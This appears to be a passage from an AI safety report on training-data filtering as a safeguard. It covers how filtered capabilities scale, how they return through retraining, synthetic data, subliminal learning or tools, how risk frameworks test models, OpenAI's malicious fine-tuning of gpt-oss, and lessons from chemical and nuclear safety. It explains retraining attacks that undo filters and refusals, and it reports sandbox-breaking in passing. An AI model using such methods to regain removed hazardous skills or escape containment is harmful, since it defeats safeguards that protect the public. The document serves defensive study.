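The researchers trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and increased the training text from about 1 billion to 99 billion tokens. At every size, GRAM with a module off did about as badly on the missing field as a model trained on filtered data. The gap between these models and an ordinary one widened with size. The researchers tentatively suggest that a small model improves on virology text mostly by learning how language works in general, which it can learn from any text. A larger model has already learned that, so more of its further improvement has to come from learning virology itself.

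Larger models also resisted retraining better, but the researchers used about half a million tokens from the missing field for every model. That was roughly 22% of the field's text in the smallest model's training set and 0.2% in the largest's, so the attack was weaker relative to the larger models. Resistance might increase much less with model size if an attacker collected more text for larger models.

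There are other reasons for caution. The researchers trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion parameters and above. They also changed a detail of the training procedure at 5 billion, which made the largest GRAM model better at the field it kept than they had intended. They measured how well the models predicted text, not what anyone could do with them. They don't know whether the later training that turns a model into an assistant would strengthen or weaken the separation. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will.

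### What a growing slowdown means

Neil Rathi and Alec Radford found a similar trend in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared two ways of filtering individual tokens. One let the model read medical tokens without training it to predict them, and the other replaced those tokens with a placeholder. For the largest model, the placeholder method produced a 7,000-fold slowdown, meaning that an unfiltered model needed one 7,000th of the computation to predict medical text equally well. Filtering whole documents produced a slowdown of about 30-fold. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

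The 1.8-billion-parameter models trained with token filtering also scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, so the effect extended beyond predicting text.

A growing slowdown does not mean that the filtered model knows less as it gets bigger. The slowdown compares it with an unfiltered model that is also improving. Rathi and Radford describe the filtered models as having smaller scaling exponents on medicine, meaning that they improve more slowly. In simplified form, if C is the computation used for training, the errors in predicting medical text are

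unfiltered: A × C^(−b), and filtered: A′ × C^(−b′), where b′ is smaller than b.

Setting the two equal shows that the filtered model performs like an unfiltered one whose computation is proportional to C^(b′/b), which rises with C as long as b′ is above zero. Suppose b′ is half of b and the developer uses 100 times as much computation. The slowdown becomes ten times larger, but the filtered model also improves as much as an unfiltered model would with ten times as much computation. Danger thresholds are usually fixed levels of ability, so a developer could report a more effective filter with each generation while its filtered models still cross the threshold. To rule this out, the developer would have to plot both the filtered models' own scores and the gap against size.

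If a filter misses a constant share of the hazardous material, more of it gets through as the training set grows. In the GRAM experiments, each field's text grew from about 2.4 million tokens for the smallest model to about 250 million for the largest. A filter that missed 1% would have let through 24,000 tokens for the smallest model and 2.5 million for the largest, the latter about five times as much as the researchers used in their retraining attack. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example. In experiments by Treutlein and colleagues, GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at piecing together scattered clues, which suggests that harmless text from neighbouring subjects may become more useful too.

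Rathi and Radford suggest that filtering could show "U-shaped" scaling, becoming more effective up to some model size and then less so, if very capable models can learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses or from a few examples found with a search tool. They found no sign of this in models up to 1.8 billion parameters, even though their best filter's labels differed from the reference labels on about 11% of tokens. When they deliberately added more errors, filtering became much less effective. Removing more text could compensate, because sufficiently large models can relearn general skills from what remains, but it also lowered performance on other subjects.

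Labelling may also get harder. Rathi and Radford got their labels from models far more capable than the ones they were training. A developer training the most capable model yet has no such labeller, and may have to rely on its previous model to identify data from which the next one could learn the dangerous capability. So the evidence favours filtering across the sizes researchers have tested, but a safety case for a much larger model would require extrapolating well beyond them.

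### Leaving out cyber training: the Claude models

Anthropic has tried to hold back a skill across several generations of commercial models. The first attempt, which ITPro reported in April 2026, was an experiment in reducing the cyber capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, summarised the result as cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, in a model that was more capable overall. A modest reduction might look like this, but models often improve unevenly anyway. Only a comparison with a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the experiment could show whether it had worked.

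With Opus 4.8, released in May, and Opus 5, released in July, Anthropic took the simpler course of avoiding training on cyber tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 attributes any cyber skill it has to general improvement. The card compares it with Opus 4.8 and with the more capable Mythos 5, in tests run without the safeguards that block dangerous requests:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
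|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: software targets where the model found at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits, about 830 targets | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147: complete exploits, 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits, 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

In OSS-Fuzz, the model has to find an unknown flaw in real software and then turn it into an exploit, a working method of attack. The Firefox and ExploitBench tests give the model a flaw and test only whether it can exploit it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, warns against conflating these two skills. Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was well behind it at exploiting them.

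The comparison with Opus 4.8 casts doubt on the idea that leaving out cyber training kept the more dangerous skill out of Opus 5. Anthropic followed the same policy for both models, which it released less than two months apart, yet complete exploits on ExploitBench rose from 2 to 99. Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic also described as having no targeted cyber training, produced none. Opus 5 closed about 75% of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, 55% on Firefox and 31% on OSS-Fuzz. Anyone who had argued in a safety case that Opus 4.8's successor would rarely build an exploit, because Opus 4.8 rarely did and the training policy was unchanged, would have been badly wrong within weeks.

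The remaining gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is hard to attribute to the omission of cyber training. It would measure the effect of that training only if Mythos 5 had received it and the two models were otherwise alike. They may differ in size, which Anthropic does not disclose. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* describes Opus 5 as a cheaper alternative to Fable 5, the safeguarded version of Mythos 5, but price is only a rough guide to size. General ability does not fully explain the gap, since Anthropic found Opus 5 comparable to Mythos 5 on many other tests and ahead on some. The amount and type of ordinary programming practice could also matter, because learning to find and fix bugs teaches much of what it takes to find vulnerabilities.

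The gap also mattered less in simulated attacks on whole networks. The AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 and judged it similar to Mythos 5. In one simulation of a company network, the early Opus 5 completed the attack in 8 of 10 attempts. Like many real networks, the simulated ones had outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so an attacker could get far into them without much skill at building new exploits. The Institute cautioned that the simulated networks were small and had no active defenders. The result still weakens any argument that a model is safe because it lacks exploit-building skill, since some of the harm doesn't require that skill.

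Omission is therefore a poor guide to what removal would do. A filter would remove the security material that omission leaves in the training data, but probably not the programming material, because programming ability is much of what customers pay for. The Claude models show that a skill can return quickly when the knowledge underneath it keeps improving, but not that filtering fails in later generations. Rather than rely on inability, Anthropic gave Opus 5 cyber safeguards close to those of Fable 5.

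The evidence from later models is inconclusive. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, in which Opus 5.5 without safeguards rediscovered 81.3% and Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%. It is unclear whether Anthropic also avoided cyber training for Opus 5.5. The test measures only how well models find vulnerabilities, and a model may have read about some of them during training. Safeguards have also spread to cheaper models. Constantin's *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits* (2026) reports that Sonnet 5 had lighter cyber safeguards than Fable 5, but that its successor, Sonnet 5.5, was the first Sonnet released with the limits previously kept for Anthropic's best models.

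### How a later model can regain the ability

Even if a developer keeps the same filter, the text it filters will change. A new collection of web pages includes papers published since the last one, and these may use new terms for the hazardous subject that a fixed list like the one used in *Deep Ignorance* would miss. The collection may also contain answers from other AI models that people posted online.

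Developers also generate training data deliberately. According to Anthropic's system card, Opus 5's training data included synthetic data from other models. This is now ordinary practice, but it can reintroduce filtered material if the model writing the data is unfiltered. When asked for biology exercises, an unfiltered model may include facts that the developer removed from the web text, or put them in words that the filter doesn't recognise. The developer can reduce this risk by filtering the generated data too, or by generating it with a filtered model. It also needs to record which model wrote each dataset, since this is hard to work out afterwards.

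Filtering generated text works only if anything dangerous in it is visible. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a trait can pass between models through data that does not mention it. In their experiment, summarised in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told one model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model on the numbers alone, and it sometimes became fond of cats too. They found this "subliminal learning" reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a smaller open model. It appeared only when the two models shared a base model, as successive versions of a product may.

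Nobody appears to have shown that a model can pass on virology in the same way, though it would be alarming if one could. A preference for cats is a single, simple trait, whereas useful knowledge of virology consists of thousands of facts. The effect may also be narrower than it first seemed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot easily check whether this explains the results for its models. For now, hazardous facts written openly in generated data are a much more likely problem than hidden ones. Still, a developer making a strong claim of inability has a reason to avoid generating data with a related, unfiltered model.

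Reinforcement learning can build a skill without hazardous documents. If a model practises long programming tasks and is rewarded for success, it may work out how to get around a restriction or make a program misbehave. A data filter has nothing to remove, because the model produces the experience itself. This route seems more likely for hacking than for biology, since a computer can check at once whether an exploit works but can't check whether a virus would spread. The developer could still screen the practice tasks and test the model periodically during training.

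The ability can also appear without any change to the weights. In ExploitBench, Anthropic ran Opus 5 once normally and once with software that told it to keep trying whenever it stopped early. This trivial change raised its average slightly, from 9.62 to 10.14 of the 16 steps towards a full attack. The AI Security Institute also expects that letting the model write more during each attempt would improve its results. Better search tools or a longer memory could help more, particularly for a filtered model that reads well and only lacks facts.

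### When to reopen the claim

A new pretraining run should always reopen the claim, even if the developer repeats the old recipe, because it produces a different set of weights. The developer can reuse measurements of how well its filter works on similar text, and experiments on smaller models that show what filtering does. It can't reuse the previous model's test scores. Smaller changes call for narrower checks:

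| Change | What it puts in doubt | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A much larger model or training set | Whether results from smaller models still apply | Filtered and unfiltered models at several sizes, with the filtered models' own scores plotted against size |
| New web text or a new data supplier | Whether the filter still catches the hazardous material | The filter's error rate on a labelled sample of the new text |
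| Data generated by another model | Whether the material returned after filtering | Which model wrote the data, and what a filter finds in it |
| Reinforcement learning on a related skill | Whether the model taught itself the ability | Capability tests during and after training |
| New tools, or more time and computing per task | Whether the model can now look up or work out what it lacks | Capability tests with the new tools and limits |
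| A large gain in a neighbouring skill, such as programming | Whether the model still needs the missing training | The full set of capability tests, including the harder tasks |

The last row matters most for omission. Programming was among the areas where Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8, and a developer relying on weak cyber skills could have treated that improvement as a warning before running any cyber tests.

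A developer may also have to review its claim because of other people's findings. If another developer's filtered model turns out to know the hazardous subject, or someone publishes a better way to elicit knowledge, every claim that relies on a similar filter or similar tests needs review. If the model's weights are public, the developer no longer controls the model, so it has to review the claim when better tools or retraining methods become available to anyone.

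How much retesting a model needs after a minor update depends on how the developer created the inability. A brief retest may be enough for a model trained on filtered data, but a model that underwent unlearning needs the full set of tests, because even harmless fine-tuning can undo unlearning.

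## What is the model's capability before safeguards?

Developers usually test a version of the model without refusals or monitoring, because those protections can fail. A model trained on filtered data has no unfiltered version to test, because the developer removed the hazardous material before training.

### Why developers measure capability first

Suppose a chatbot could explain how to make a toxin but refuses to. A test of the chatbot as sold would show that it gives customers no help. But someone who steals the weights can train the model to stop refusing and run it without monitoring. A developer deciding how well to guard the weights therefore needs to know what the model could do without these safeguards.

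OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) gave each model two scores in each of four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. The pre-mitigation score was for a "worst known case" version, fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse "without any mitigations in place". The post-mitigation score came from the same tests on a version with its safeguards. Each score was low, medium, high or critical.

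OpenAI used the two scores for different decisions. If a model's pre-mitigation score was high or critical, OpenAI had to protect the model more strongly against theft. OpenAI could release a model only if its post-mitigation score was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was high or below. OpenAI could therefore release a model that scored high in cybersecurity without safeguards and medium with them, but had to give its weights extra security.

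OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the two scores with two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High in biology or cybersecurity needs stronger security, and it needs safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it. OpenAI must stop developing a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI also stopped rerunning capability tests on the safeguarded model, an approach it now calls "flawed", and instead assesses each safeguard separately.

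The capability finding therefore matters more than it did in 2023. If a model's results stay below the warning levels OpenAI set in advance, OpenAI's internal safety group may conclude that the model is below High capability and recommend no further action.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced its first Critical finding, for the cybersecurity skills of its model Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Such findings now affect how the company trains models as well as whether it releases them. In August, when the company had only preliminary evidence about Astra, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described work on stronger safeguards "across all stages of the training process". 日本時事新聞's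 *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that in November the company published measures for research, internal use and external release, including training models without internet access.

### Where filtering fits in the frameworks

In 2023 OpenAI listed "redacting training data" as a mitigation, alongside refusals and restrictions on who may use a model. Read literally, this means a filtered model's pre-mitigation score has to come from a version trained on the unredacted data. OpenAI did not explain how it would get that version.

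OpenAI's 2025 wording is narrower. The company commits to testing "a version of the model that has a negligible rate of safety-based refusals" with the best available supporting software, and to fine-tuning that version if it plans to release the weights. This removes the refusals but not the effects of any data filtering, even though the same document lists "training-data filtering to erase specific risk-enabling knowledge" alongside refusal training as a possible safeguard against malicious users.

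Suppose a filter brings a model from just above OpenAI's High threshold to just below it. OpenAI tests the filtered model, finds it below High and may take no further action. Nobody has to assess the filter as a safeguard, because only models that reach High need a report on how well their safeguards work. OpenAI would have had to assess the filter if it had worked less well and left the model above High.

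In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, but described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The new version could specify whether a filter counts as a safeguard or as part of the model under test.

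Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and in April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. It applies mitigations before a model reaches a critical level, "as part of our standard model development approach" (Google DeepMind, 2025). A model developed this way may already have some protections when evaluators first measure it. If those protections include data filtering, the first measurement already reflects the filtering.

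The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for testing models without safety mechanisms, such as harmlessness training, that could hide a capability. Refusal training is one such mechanism, because a model trained to refuse still has the capability. A training-data filter that works leaves the model without the capability, so the natural reading of the policy is that the developer need not undo the filter. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 had a similar limit, because switching off the safeguards did not give the model the cyber training that Anthropic had left out.

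The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives filtering and cleaning training data as an example of a safety mitigation, so a developer can cite its data filter as one. This doesn't settle whether the developer should test the capabilities of the model trained on the filtered data or those of a hypothetical model trained without the filter.

### A safeguard with no earlier version

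For most safeguards, a developer can easily get a version of the model without the safeguard. It can turn off a monitor, or keep a copy of the model from before refusal training or unlearning. With capability localisation, it can switch the hazardous module back on, unless it has already deleted the module.

A developer that filters its training data has no unfiltered version of the model to test. Copies saved earlier in training don't help, because they were trained on the same filtered text, only for less time. The developer would have to train a second model from scratch on unfiltered data. For a leading model, this could nearly double the cost of training, and it would create the dangerous model that the filter was supposed to prevent. A smaller unfiltered model would be cheaper and safer, but the developer would have to extrapolate from it to the full-sized model.

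Filtering also comes too early to follow the usual process. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes a process in which developers first assess whether a model crosses a capability threshold, then apply mitigations if it does. But a developer has to choose its filter before training, when there is no model to assess, so it can only rely on a forecast, perhaps based on how an earlier, unfiltered model performed.

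OpenAI's 2023 framework already used forecasts, committing the company to act if it expected a model to reach a high pre-mitigation score. A developer could use the same kind of forecast to estimate how an unfiltered twin would score, without having to train the twin. The estimate would be rough, but it would show whether the filter was likely to be what kept the model from being dangerous.

### Safeguard or property of the model?

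Clymer and colleagues classified filtering and unlearning as forms of control, and all their control arguments require the developer to keep the weights secure. They expected a developer to remove dangerous facts and then keep checking whether the system had relearned them. If it had, the developer would reset its memory or erase the facts again. The developer can't do this to a stolen copy, which helps explain the security requirement.

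The Frontier Model Forum counts data filtering, unlearning and distillation as mitigations, but groups them separately from refusal training, monitoring and limits on access, under "Capability Limitation Mitigations". It warns that users can supply the missing knowledge and that models may infer it, and it recommends against relying on filtering alone.

Siddiqui and colleagues use a still broader category, capability control, which runs from filtering training data to blocking outputs after release. They distinguish it from alignment. Whether an aligned model should answer a question can depend on context, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. Capability control is meant to set limits that hold in every context. The category is useful for planning several layers of protection, but it groups data filtering, which might still limit a stolen model, with output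 monitoring, which cannot.

The case for treating a training-data filter as part of the model is that it does nothing after training ends. A thief who copies the weights leaves any monitor behind and can often undo refusal training with little effort, but the weights contain no filter to remove. Knowledge the model never acquired stays missing from the stolen copy until someone supplies it. That knowledge is missing whether or not the weights are secure, though securing them makes it harder to supply.

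Clymer and colleagues require an inability argument to hold even if the model's weights are published and fine-tuned. If a filtered model meets that condition, the developer can make an inability argument, whatever we call the method. If the model meets it only while the developer limits fine-tuning and search, the argument is partly about control. The same filter could therefore support an inability argument for one model and not for another.

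OpenAI's categories overlap too. OpenAI includes "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims that could show that a misaligned model is safe. It lists possible safeguards for the other claims, but for this one it writes "Not applicable, as this involves capability evaluation". A plain inability claim can therefore serve the purpose of a safeguard. Lee and colleagues also expect the types of claim in AI safety cases to overlap, and regard this as legitimate.

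The label matters mainly because it determines which rules apply. If a filter counts as a safeguard in the 2023 sense, the developer has to secure the filtered model's weights as if they were as capable as those of the same model trained without the filter, although a thief could not get the unfiltered model's knowledge from them. If the filter counts as a property of the model, the developer may never have to show that it works.

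A better reading of "before safeguards" is "after an attacker has undone everything they realistically could". OpenAI's 2025 framework comes close to this, since its tests are meant to approximate the capability that an adversary "could extract from the deployment candidate model". For a filtered model, this means testing the filtered weights after a serious attempt to restore the missing knowledge. The developer should still report the evidence about the filter, because it helps explain the result.

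### Four baselines

"The model before safeguards" could mean the filtered model as it stands, its unfiltered twin, the filtered model after hostile fine-tuning, or the filtered model with search tools. The invented virology example from the retraining discussion, with an invented search result added here, shows how much the choice matters. In that example, specialists judged that a model would start to give a novice useful help at a score of 45%.

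| Baseline | Score | Danger threshold (45%) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model as it stands | 27% | Below | What can a user get from it by prompting alone? |
| Unfiltered twin | 70% | Above | What would the model have been able to do without the filter? |
| Filtered model, fine-tuned on 50 million tokens of virology | 38% | Below | What could someone with the weights and that much text get from it? |
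| Filtered model, fine-tuned on 200 million tokens | 52% | Above | What could someone with four times as much text get from it? |
| Filtered model with search tools | 56% | Above | What can a user get if the model can look things up? |

Two developers with the same model could reach different conclusions even if all their test results were accurate. A developer that tested only the filtered model as it stands would conclude that the model needed no safeguards against misuse in virology. Another could treat the twin as the pre-mitigation version and conclude that the model needed strong safeguards and strong security. If the tests included fine-tuning, the conclusion would depend on the attacker's budget.

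The first baseline is appropriate for a chatbot that has no search tool and nobody outside the company can fine-tune. Evaluators still have to remove its refusals and prompt it well. A score of 27% is then good evidence of what users can get from the product, but poor evidence of what someone who stole the model could do.

The twin's score shows how much the developer is relying on the filter. If the twin had scored 30%, the filter would have made little difference, and the model would be safe mainly because it was weak. With a twin that scores 70%, a serious fault in the filter could take the model far past the threshold, so the evidence about the filter has to be much stronger. The developer can also use the twin's score to estimate how dangerous the next model could be if its filter fails. But the score should not determine how well the developer guards the filtered weights. If the developer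 trains a full-sized twin, that model needs its own strong security until it is deleted.

Fine-tuning matters most when someone outside the company can get the weights or train the model through a paid service. In those cases, the developer has to report the attacker's budget with the score, because the 38% alone would be misleading.

The search result is the hardest to interpret because the specialists set the 45% threshold for a model answering from its own knowledge, and part of the 56% is due to the search tool. OpenAI defines its High threshold in biology by how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, which already included search engines. The developer should therefore also test people who have search but no model.

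Suppose novices score 40% on the virology questions with a search engine, and 43% with both the search engine and the filtered model. The model has then added little, even though it scores 56% when tested alone with search. If the novices instead score 60% with both, the model is helping them a lot despite never having learned virology.

The developer could respond by training the model to refuse virology questions, though filtering may make this harder. Siddiqui and colleagues cite an argument that removing examples of an unwanted capability can make it harder to control later, because the model forms a less developed representation of the subject. A model with a less developed representation of virology may be worse at recognising dangerous questions about it.

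An attacker who has a model's weights can combine fine-tuning and search, much like the combined attack in *Deep Ignorance*, so a developer that publishes a model's weights needs to test both together. OpenAI counts enabling fine-tuning or releasing weights as a change that can require a new assessment. A model that passed its tests as a closed chatbot may therefore need different tests later, even if its weights have not changed.

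### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025, when it released the weights of the two gpt-oss models, whose pretraining data it had filtered. Testing the unmodified models would have shown little about what attackers could do with them.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers played the attacker, using a method they called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they used reinforcement learning to train the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges by writing and running code. The biology test thus combined two of the four baselines, hostile fine-tuning and search.

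The maliciously fine-tuned model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its High threshold in both fields. At most, it slightly increased the biological capability available from models that anyone could download. OpenAI used these results in deciding to release the weights. Three independent groups of experts reviewed the method, and OpenAI reported adopting many of their recommendations.

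Retraining the model was a far better test for published weights than a set of prompts. It did not require a matching model trained on unfiltered data, and the people who did it worked at one of the companies most experienced in retraining, so few attackers could have matched them at the time.

The result still does not establish a lasting upper limit on what gpt-oss can do. Failure after reinforcement learning is weaker evidence of inability than failure after training on good examples, and OpenAI treats the result of any one-time attempt to bring out a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what might emerge in use. If better methods of bringing out capabilities appear, OpenAI can't recall gpt-oss.

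The two comparisons also support different claims. Scoring below o3 supports an inability claim if o3 was below the danger threshold, and the size of the safety margin depends on how far below it o3 was. Adding little to what other downloadable models can do supports a claim about marginal risk, which could hold even if all of those models were dangerous. If every developer compares its model with the last one released, a series of small increases can add up to a large one. OpenAI would accept weaker safeguards on grounds of marginal risk only after confirming that another developer had released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than that developer's.

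It is also unclear how much filtering contributed to the gpt-oss result. The models may have stayed below o3 because they were less capable in general. Browsing may also have supplied much of what the filter removed, in which case an unfiltered version might have done about as well in the biology test. To measure the filter's contribution, OpenAI would have had to give an otherwise identical unfiltered model the same malicious fine-tuning and web access.

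## What do older safety fields teach about removing hazards?

Engineers in older fields have long distinguished between removing a hazard and adding protection against it, and they prefer to remove it where they can. Chemical engineers, nuclear regulators and geneticists have also had to decide what proof to require when someone claims that a hazard is gone, which nobody has settled for filtered models.

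### Why removal comes first

In 1974, an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. It inspired Trevor Kletz, of the chemical company ICI, to write "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", which he gave as a lecture in 1977 and published in 1978. *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes the lecture as the first clear account of what engineers now call inherently safer design. Kletz suggested that companies eliminate hazards where feasible instead of relying on safety systems and procedures to manage them (AIChE, 2012).

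Chemical engineers usually divide inherently safer design into four strategies. Kletz called them intensification, substitution, attenuation and limitation of effects, but the Center for Chemical Process Safety later chose simpler terms, which Chemical Processing's *Use Elegant Design to Bolster Inherent Safety* sets out:

- Minimise: keep less of the hazardous material. A plant can make a toxic intermediate in small amounts and use it at once, instead of storing it in a tank.
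- Substitute: use a less hazardous material. A plant can clean its equipment with water and detergent instead of a flammable solvent.
- Moderate: use the material in a less hazardous form or under milder conditions. In an example from NSPE's *How to Make Process Plants Inherently Safer*, concentrated ammonia that escapes vaporises quickly and forms a toxic cloud. Ammonia diluted with water to 19% does not boil at ordinary temperatures, so it forms no large cloud.
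- Simplify: remove complexity that makes errors more likely. If a reaction vessel can withstand the highest pressure the reaction could reach, the plant may not need a complicated system to relieve the pressure.

Workplace safety specialists have a similar ranking of protective measures, called the hierarchy of controls. If workers are breathing in solvent fumes, the best solution is elimination, which means giving up the task that needs the solvent. The next best is substitution with a safer solvent, followed by engineering controls such as an extractor hood, administrative controls such as limits on working hours, and finally protective equipment such as respirators.

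ISO 12100, the international standard for the safety of machinery, sets out three steps in a fixed order. The designer first makes the machine itself less dangerous, for example by limiting the force of a moving arm, then adds guards and other protective devices, and finally provides warnings and instructions about any remaining risk. The designer may not substitute a later step for an earlier one, such as by using a warning label instead of fitting a guard.

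Removal ranks first because it does not depend on a device working or a person acting. A respirator protects a worker only if it fits and the worker remembers to wear it. Ellis, in *Making Facilities Safer by Design*, notes that accidents normally involve the failure of several protective barriers, and that "bolt-on" protection "can and does fail". If a plant has no tank of toxic gas, then a broken valve, a tired operator or an unforeseen fault can't release the gas. Designed inability has the same appeal, since it also applies to prompts that nobody tested.

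Removing a hazard is often impossible, however, and The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On* gives both technical and economic reasons. A refinery can't eliminate flammable liquids, because it sells them, and an AI developer has much the same problem with programming skill. Designers also overlook some hazards, and the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) says that people will inevitably discover some only when a system is in operation.

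### What nuclear designers must prove

A nuclear reactor's containment building is designed to hold radioactive material if the core melts. Some accidents could break or bypass the building, and no feasible measure would then limit the consequences enough. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose standards many countries use in their own regulations, requires designers to "practically eliminate" these accidents. The requirement covers any sequence of events that could lead to a large release of radioactivity, or to one too early for the authorities to protect people.

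The IAEA's *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination*, published in January 2024, allows two kinds of proof that an accident has been practically eliminated. Preferably, the designer shows that the accident is physically impossible because the laws of nature prevent it. This proof can't rely on active components or on anything an operator does, and the IAEA acknowledges that it is possible only in very specific cases. Otherwise, the designer has to show with a high level of confidence that the accident is extremely unlikely.

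Designers of different reactors may need different kinds of evidence to show that they have dealt with the same accident. If a core melts while the reactor is at high pressure, molten material may burst out and violently heat the air in the containment building. In a pressurised heavy water reactor, the fuel sits in tubes that fail quickly when it overheats, so the pressure falls before much of the core can melt. This makes the accident physically impossible. A reactor with a single large pressure vessel needs another way to release the pressure. The designer can add valves and show that operators would have time to open them, but this shows only that the accident is extremely unlikely.

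A proof of impossibility also covers only the conditions the designer analysed. In many reactors, the nuclear reaction weakens as the power rises, so a runaway increase in power is physically impossible. But in some designs, the control rods could melt before the fuel does. If operators then flooded the core with water that lacked neutron-absorbing boron, the chain reaction could start again. The IAEA says the designer has to analyse this case separately and show that it is extremely unlikely.

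The IAEA wants designers to show that an accident is extremely unlikely through engineering and physical analysis, with probabilities in support. It says that meeting a numerical target is not enough by itself. Designers of new nuclear plants typically aim for less than one case of core damage per 100,000 years of reactor operation, but they must still assume that the core will melt and provide ways to protect the containment building.

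If one component's failure could lead directly to disaster, as when a reactor vessel bursts, later barriers offer no protection. The designer must therefore show high quality at every stage of the component's life, including design, manufacture and inspection in use. This is process evidence, which nuclear regulators also want for safety software.

The IAEA also demands completeness. Designers have to search for dangerous sequences by starting both from the ways containment could fail and from the accidents that could melt the core. They have to include periods when the reactor is shut down and the building is open, as well as spent fuel stored elsewhere on the site. They can't leave out a type of accident just because it seems unlikely. Even then, the IAEA says that practical elimination does not replace measures to limit the damage from severe accidents or remove the need for emergency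 planning.

### Weakened bacteria after Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to move genes between unrelated species. Some of them worried that a bacterium carrying a foreign gene might escape from a laboratory and cause disease, and in 1974 they called for a voluntary pause on certain experiments. About 150 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could continue with suitable containment. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had little data to go on when it issued detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines, reprinted in NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976), state that the hazards "may be guessed at, speculated about, or voted upon" but not known for certain.

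The NIH guidelines combined physical and biological containment. Physical containment had four levels, from P1 (ordinary good laboratory practice) to P4 (a sealed specialist facility). Biological containment meant working with an organism unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes three levels of biological containment for the gut bacterium *E. coli*.

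The lowest level, EK1, used K12, a common laboratory strain that does not usually settle in the human gut. But it can survive passing through and might transfer its foreign DNA to bacteria that live there. For EK2, researchers had to weaken the strain, the DNA that carried the foreign gene into it, or both. For example, they could make the bacterium dependent on special nutrients or sensitive to the bile salts in the gut. They then had to show in laboratory tests that the changes worked. EK3 required further tests in animals, including humans or other primates, and in other relevant environments.

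*Appendix I* of a later version of the guidelines sets the EK2 limit at less than one escape in 100 million under specified conditions. An escape could be either the survival of the bacterium or the transfer of its foreign DNA to another organism, so showing that the weakened bacterium died would not have been enough.

Researchers who built a strain had to submit detailed data on it to an advisory committee, and the NIH Director decided whether to certify it. By January 1977 the Director had certified a strain called χ1776, but only in combination with either of two plasmids, which are small rings of DNA used to carry genes. The Director had also certified a virus derived from the bacteriophage lambda. Nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system.

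A limit of one in 100 million can be tested in bacteria because they are easy to grow in huge numbers. By the formula for a run of failures, testers need about 300 million cells with no survivors to be 95% confident that the survival rate is below the limit. A millilitre of dense culture holds roughly a billion cells, so a small flask is enough if each cell's survival is independent of the others'. A test of this size is not feasible for a language model, because it would mean running 300 million long laboratory-planning tasks and having experts mark them.

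Whether the limit was strict enough depended on how many bacteria could escape. At a survival rate of one in 100 million, a spill of 1,000 cells would leave an average of 0.00001 survivors. Ten litres of dense culture contain about 10 trillion cells and could leave 100,000 survivors. This helps explain why the guidelines generally prohibited cultures of more than 10 litres if they contained foreign DNA known to make harmful products. A language model's low success rate calls for the same calculation, because a popular model may receive a very large number of requests.

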